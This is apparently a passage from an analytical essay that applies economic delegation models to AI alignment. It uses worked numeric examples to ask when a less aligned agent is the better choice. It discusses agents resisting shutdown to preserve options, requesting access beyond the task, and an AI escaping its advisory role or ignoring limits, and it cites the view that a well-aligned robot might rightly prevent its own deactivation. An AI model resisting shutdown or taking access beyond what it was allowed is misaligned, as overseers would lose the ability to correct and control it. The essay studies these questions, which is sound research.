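If agents resist shutdown because it removes options, the theory also predicts how quickly resistance should increase with the number of options. Suppose an agent does not yet know its next goal, and the reward of every outcome, including shutdown, is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent can expect a reward of 1/2 if it shuts down now and k/(k + 1) if it stays on and can later choose among k outcomes. It should therefore give up no reward to stay on for one outcome, up to 1/6 for two, and up to 2/5 for nine. The experimenters would have to make sure the new outcomes differed from the agent's point of view, or they would repeat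 the mistake of counting every state in Dreamland.

A similar experiment could test why agents ask for more access than their task requires. An agent might be preparing for later tasks, as an official might seek discretion for future decisions, or it might have misjudged the current task. We could tell some agents that more tasks will follow and others that none will. If the first group asks for more access than the second, it is probably doing so partly to keep options open for later tasks.

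Even then, the agent's goals might be acceptable. Turner and Tadepalli point out that we would want a mapmaking robot to prevent its own deactivation, as long as its goals matched ours. Likewise, an assistant that asks for access it will need tomorrow may be doing its job well, provided its user is free to refuse.

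## When is a less aligned agent the better choice?

We can't use the single-agent power-seeking theorems to determine whether an assistant's extra access is good for its user, because the user has no payoff in them. Suppose a robot can choose among three rooms, with rewards drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Its POWER is 3/4. A user who receives the same reward as the robot also expects 3/4. A user whose rewards are unrelated to the robot's expects 1/2, and one who receives 1 minus the robot's reward expects 1/4. If we lock one room, the robot's POWER falls to 2/3 in all three cases, but the first user loses, the second is unaffected and the third gains.

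Delegation models include the principal's payoff, so we can ask which agent the principal should choose. The ally principle is that the principal should choose the agent whose preferences are closest to their own. Economists and political scientists have found several exceptions, but they are exceptions to different claims. For example, showing that an indifferent agent won't learn doesn't show that a biased agent is better than an unbiased one.

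### Authority and effort

Having the right to decide can motivate an agent to learn. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over the decision). A boss who knows nothing about a subordinate's proposal may approve it, so the subordinate can have real authority without formal authority.

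In their model, a principal and an agent consider several projects that look identical at first. Some are so bad that neither would choose a project at random. The principal's favourite is worth B to the principal and βb to the agent. The agent's favourite is worth b to the agent and αB to the principal. α and β are between 0 and 1. Each can make an effort to learn what every project is worth, and the agent succeeds with probability e and the principal with probability E.

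If the principal has formal authority, an informed principal picks their own favourite and an uninformed one approves whatever the agent proposes. If the agent has formal authority, an informed agent picks their own favourite and an uninformed one follows the principal's advice. Before subtracting the cost of effort, the agent expects:

- Eβb + (1 − E)eb if the principal has authority;
- eb + (1 − e)Eβb if the agent has authority.

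The agent's return to effort is the rate at which these payoffs rise with e. It is (1 − E)b under the principal's authority and (1 − βE)b under the agent's. With b = 1 and E = β = 1/2, the returns are 1/2 and 3/4. The difference, E(1 − β)b, is the chance that the principal is informed multiplied by what the agent loses when the principal's favourite replaces the agent's.

If β = 1, the two returns are equal, because the agent likes the principal's choice as much as their own. Authority can still have an indirect effect, since a principal without it has less reason to search. Suppose that B, b and β are all 1, α is 1/2, and efforts e and E cost e² and E². Moving authority from the principal to the agent then lowers the principal's chance of being informed from 43% to 33% and raises the agent's from 29% to 33%.

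Alignment in this model has two parts, α and β. A low β makes an agent with authority work harder, because they like the principal's choice less, while a low α only makes the agent's choices worse for the principal. Aghion and Tirole describe a special case in which α and β both equal the probability that the two parties have the same favourite. We can use this case to see whether the extra effort is ever worth the worse choices.

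Suppose B = b = 1, E is fixed at 1/2, and effort costs e^(1+s)/(1+s), where a lower s makes effort more responsive to incentives. If s = 1, the principal does best with a perfectly aligned agent. If s = 1/4, a perfectly aligned agent with authority learns only 6% of the time, and the principal's expected payoff is 0.531. An agent with authority and an 80% chance of sharing the principal's favourite learns 13% of the time, which raises the expected payoff to 0.539. Keeping authority would give the principal at most 0.531. A little misalignment therefore helps slightly, and in this example only if E is greater than s.

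Aligned agents also share more of what they know. Suppose the agent has information that would make the principal's search easier. If the principal has authority, the agent gets βb when the principal is informed and expects eb when the principal is not, so the agent will share the information only if β is greater than e. An agent with a 60% chance of learning (e = 0.6) would share it if β were 0.7 but not if β were 0.5.

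### A zealot who agrees with the legislature

In Gailmard and Patty's model, a legislature that wants expertise needs officials who care about policy, but they don't have to be biased. Slackers never learn, whatever their views, because they don't care about policy, while zealots do care and sometimes learn. Gailmard and Patty note that if the legislature and its officials fully agreed on policy, zealots would still become experts and would use their knowledge exactly as the legislature wanted.

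We can check this in the three-shock example by moving the zealots' ideal point b from 1/2 to 0, which is the legislature's target. With discretion of D = 1, an expert now cancels every shock, and one period of expertise is worth 2/3 to a zealot instead of 1/2. With the same wages, cost of expertise and share of zealots, zealots now learn if their chance of keeping the job is at least 10%, rather than 80%. If their jobs are completely secure, the legislature's total loss falls from 1.15 to 0.64.

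Agreement therefore makes zealots more willing to learn and makes their decisions better for the legislature. Gailmard and Patty conclude that a legislature can get expertise only by accepting some politicisation, but this depends on their assumption that every zealot disagrees with the legislature at least slightly. They reasonably defend this assumption on the grounds that complete agreement seems to be exceptional, but that is no reason for the legislature to prefer an official who disagrees.

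### When a small bias helps

Ball and Gao find that a principal can strictly prefer a biased agent. The principal encourages the agent to learn by leaving a gap in the menu of decisions the agent may choose from. An unbiased agent who learns nothing has the same favourite decision as the principal, so a gap that removes it hurts them both. With a biased agent, the principal can place the gap around the agent's favourite uninformed decision and keep options closer to the principal's.

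In the earlier example, the principal wants the decision to match a state between 0 and 1. If the menu leaves out everything between 0.4 and 0.6, an unbiased agent who learns nothing chooses 0.4 or 0.6, each 0.1 from the principal's best guess of 0.5. If the principal instead uses an agent who always wants a decision 0.03 higher than the principal does, and moves the whole menu up by 0.03, the new agent's options are in the same position relative to their ideal decisions, so they make the same effort as the unbiased agent.

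If the new agent learns nothing, they are indifferent between 0.43 and 0.63, and Ball and Gao assume that the agent chooses 0.43, which the principal prefers. This choice is only 0.07 from 0.5, so the principal's squared loss is 0.0051 lower than before when the agent is uninformed. When the agent is informed, every decision is 0.03 higher than before, which adds 0.0009 to the loss. If the agent learns 70% of the time, the first effect lowers the principal's average loss by 0.0015 and the second raises it by 0.0006.

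More generally, let h be half the width of the gap, t the agent's bias and e the probability that the agent learns. Keeping the gap and the effort fixed, and with t no larger than h, the principal's gain from the bias is

2(1 − e)ht − t².

When t is small, the first term is larger than the second, so a small bias helps. A bias above 2(1 − e)h does harm. If there is no gap, h is 0, so any bias does harm.

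Ball and Gao prove the result for squared losses, a constant bias and states distributed symmetrically around their mean. Write c(e) for the agent's cost of effort, and e₀ for the effort an unbiased agent would make with no restrictions. Some small bias is then strictly better than none if

c′(e₀)/c″(e₀) > 1 − e₀.

If the cost of effort is proportional to e², the condition requires that an unbiased agent with a free choice would learn more than half the time. For another cost function, which Ball and Gao take from Szalay, the agent would have to learn more than 63% of the time. When agents learn less often than this, the condition doesn't hold, and the principal may have no reason to create a gap.

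The helpful biases are small. With uniformly distributed states and Szalay's cost function, the best bias is never more than about 0.045. By comparison, delegating to an already informed agent is worthwhile for any bias below 0.5. A principal choosing among real candidates would need to measure their biases quite precisely to benefit.

### Agents who are less sure

In *Optimally Biased Expertise*, the principal and the agent want the same thing but start with different beliefs. For example, a president must appoint a minister to choose between policies L and R. Everyone gets a payoff of 1 if the minister chooses the correct policy and 0 otherwise, and the president thinks there is a 90% chance that R is correct.

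Suppose first that the minister can learn the answer at a personal cost of 0.3. A minister who shares the president's belief expects 0.9 from choosing R without learning and only 0.7 from learning, so they don't learn. A minister who thinks the policies equally likely to be right expects only 0.5 without learning, which is less than 0.7, so they learn and always choose correctly. The president therefore estimates that delegating to the undecided minister raises the chance of a correct choice from 90% to 100%.

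The undecided minister has no disadvantage here because learning reveals everything. In the full model, the minister chooses what kind of evidence to collect and pays in proportion to the uncertainty they expect it to remove. Ministers look harder for some mistakes than for others, depending on what they already believe. The table shows the results if we set the price of information so that ministers who investigate stop when they are 90% sure of either policy.

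| Minister's initial belief in R | Chooses R when R is right | Chooses L when L is right | President's estimate of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 67.5% | 97.5% | 70.5% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 75% | 97.5% | 67.5% | 94.5% |
| 90% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

The minister who is 75% sure of R is the best of these. They investigate, unlike the minister who agrees with the president, and they rarely reject R by mistake. For two policies with these payoffs, we can show that the best minister's odds are the square root of the president's, as long as a minister with those odds would investigate. The president's odds are 9 to 1, so the best minister's are 3 to 1.

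A minister who leans the other way is much worse than an ally, so the result does not support disagreement in general. The president also has to know what each candidate believes, and *Optimally Biased Expertise* assumes that candidates have public reputations for their views. The paper adds that a suitable difference in preferences would work as well as a difference in beliefs.

### Agents who already know the answer

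The ally principle can also fail when agents are fully informed from the start, depending on which version we mean. In *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, Anesi and Seidmann (2009) test two versions. The usual one is about whom to appoint. In the other, the principal gives the closer agent more discretion, meaning a menu that contains the more distant agent's menu.

Suppose the state is 0, 1/2 or 1 with equal probability. The principal wants the decision to equal the state, the agent wants it to be higher by a fixed bias, and both have squared losses. Anesi and Seidmann's formulas give these menus:

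| Agent's bias | Best menu | Principal's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.03, 0.57, 1.03 | 0.002 |
| 0.4 | 0.10, 0.70, 1.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.6 | 0.30, 0.90 | 0.087 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.167 |

When the bias rises from 0.3 to 0.4, all three options move upwards. Neither menu contains the other, so the closer agent does not have more discretion in this sense. The principal still prefers to appoint the closer agent. In this example, though, the principal is indifferent between agents with a bias of 1/4 or less, because they all give the principal the ideal decision in every state, so Anesi and Seidmann are not quite right that the preference is always strict.

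In their model, the principal can also do better with an agent who cannot tell some of the states apart, provided there are at least four states and the bias is neither very small nor very large. Suppose the states are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the bias is 0.3. The principal's average loss is 0.0178 with a full expert, and 0.0164 with an equally biased agent who can't distinguish 1/3 from 2/3. The second agent makes cruder decisions, but is less tempted to choose one that is too high. So if an agency has less expertise than it could, we can't assume that the principal gave up expertise to get loyalty.

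The appointment version does fail in Jo's model, where an agency consists of a boss and a subordinate who both know the shock. The subordinate chooses a policy, and the boss can replace it at a fixed cost, so the boss tolerates outcomes close enough to their own ideal.

Suppose the legislature's target is 0, the subordinate's ideal point is −3, and the boss will accept any outcome within 2 of their own ideal point. The subordinate chooses the acceptable outcome closest to −3. The result is −2 with a boss at 0, −1 with a boss at 1, and 0 with a boss at 2. The legislature therefore prefers a boss whose ideal point is on the other side of its target from the subordinate's. Jo calls this the overshooting effect.

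Overshooting can backfire if the boss doesn't always notice what the subordinate has done. If the boss in this example notices 55% of the time, a subordinate facing a boss at 2 will risk choosing −3. The legislature then misses its target by an average of 2.45, whereas with a boss at 1 it misses by only 1. If the cost of changing a policy instead rises smoothly with the size of the change, the subordinate always gets their ideal outcome, whatever the boss's views.

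In this model, the agency as a whole can be perfectly aligned with the legislature even though its boss is poorly aligned. The ally principle fails for each appointment considered separately because the legislature cares about the policy the two appointees produce together.

### Choosing between a human and an AI

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's model to an organisation that uses both a human and an AI. The AI learns what the projects are worth with probability E, without effort, and then picks or recommends the one the principal prefers. The human has to make an effort to learn this, and is the less aligned agent because they may prefer a different project.

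Giving an AI authority can make the human "fall asleep at the wheel", because the human has less reason to learn about a decision that the AI will often make. The principal should still give the AI authority if E is at least α. When E is lower, the choice depends on how much harder the human would work if given authority.

Suppose B = 1, b = 1/2, α = 0.9 and E = β = 1/2, and that effort costs e²/2. With authority, the human learns 37.5% of the time and the principal expects 0.65. If the AI has authority, the human learns 25% of the time and the principal expects 0.61. The human should therefore decide, despite being less aligned. Athey and colleagues state that with this kind of cost the AI should have authority whenever αβ is at most 1, which would always be true. Their algebra seems to contain a slip. When E is below α, the correct condition is

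1 + αβ − 2α ≥ E(β − α),

and it fails in this example.

A better AI can also make the principal worse off. Suppose a perfectly aligned human working alone would be certain to learn. With the same quadratic cost, adding an AI that has authority and succeeds half the time reduces the human's chance of learning to 50%, so the chance that at least one of them succeeds is only 75%. Athey and colleagues therefore suggest that an organisation might deliberately use a less reliable AI than it could.

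The principal might even want a biased AI. In the earlier example with human authority, suppose that the AI's recommendation is worth slightly less to the principal, 0.9 instead of 1, and much less to the human, a tenth as much as their favourite project instead of half as much. The human works harder to avoid relying on the AI and learns 47.5% of the time, which raises the principal's expected payoff from 0.65 to 0.66. Athey and colleagues call such an AI antagonistic.

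These effects concern the search for good projects, and may not apply to oversight meant to prevent misconduct. Aghion and Tirole point out that when everyone knows in advance what counts as wrongdoing, as with embezzlement, closer monitoring makes agents behave better. So a hospital might worry that using an AI to suggest diagnoses will make doctors less careful, but not have the same worry about software that checks for stolen drugs.

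Athey and colleagues also assume that an AI is easier to align than a person. They acknowledge that giving it the right objective is difficult, but in their main model an AI that succeeds is perfectly aligned with the principal. If the AI might have goals of its own, the principal has to compare two agents that may both be misaligned, and a human who puts in little effort may be useful mainly as a check on the AI.

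### What if the agent can add options?

Most of these models assume that the principal knows every option the agent has and that the agent cannot get more. Some of the arguments for choosing a less aligned agent fail without this assumption.

Aghion and Tirole discuss a referee's example in which the agent knows from the start about an extra project that it likes and the principal doesn't. In the first example, with b = 1 and E = β = 1/2, suppose the extra project is worth 0.6 to the agent. An agent with authority can now take this project even if it learns nothing, so learning is worth only 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 to it. This is less than the return of 1/2 when the principal has authority, so giving the agent authority now reduces its effort. Aghion and Tirole reply that the principal would rule out such a project in advance or keep a veto over it, but that only works if the principal knows what to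 rule out and the agent obeys.

Ball and Gao's case for a biased agent disappears if the agent can restore the missing options. The agent then always chooses their favourite decision, which adds t² to the principal's expected loss whether or not the agent has learned anything. The agent's effort doesn't depend on t, so an unbiased agent is best.

The argument for an undecided minister doesn't rely on banning anything, so restoring banned options can't affect it, but adding a new option might. Suppose ministers can learn everything by giving up 0.3 of their payoff, and they discover a compromise policy worth 0.8 whether L or R is right. The undecided minister now prefers the compromise to learning, which would leave a payoff of only 0.7. The president expects 0.8 from this minister and 0.9 from an ally who simply chooses R. If learning reduced the minister's payoff by only 0.15, the undecided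 minister would still learn and would still be the better choice.

In Jo's example, which boss is better depends on whether the subordinate or the boss gains the extra freedom. If the subordinate makes interference harder, so that the boss accepts anything within 4 of their ideal point, the distant boss at 2 produces an outcome of −2 and the allied boss at 0 produces −3, so the distant boss is still better. But if the boss can overrule the subordinate freely, the ally is better, because the ally produces the legislature's target while the distant boss produces 2.

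An antagonistic AI is useful only as an adviser. If the AI in the earlier example could act on its own recommendations, the principal would expect 0.56, compared with 0.61 from an unbiased AI with the same authority. An organisation that biased its AI to keep people alert would therefore lose more if the AI escaped its advisory role.

Gailmard and Patty's zealot with an ideal point of 0 is the safest agent in this respect. In the three-shock example, this expert would make the same choices with unlimited discretion as with D = 1. An expert with an ideal point of 0.9 is also worth employing if the limit holds, because the legislature's average loss is then 0.6, compared with 0.67 if it sets x = 0 itself. If this expert can ignore the limit, the loss rises to 0.9, and the legislature would do better without an expert.
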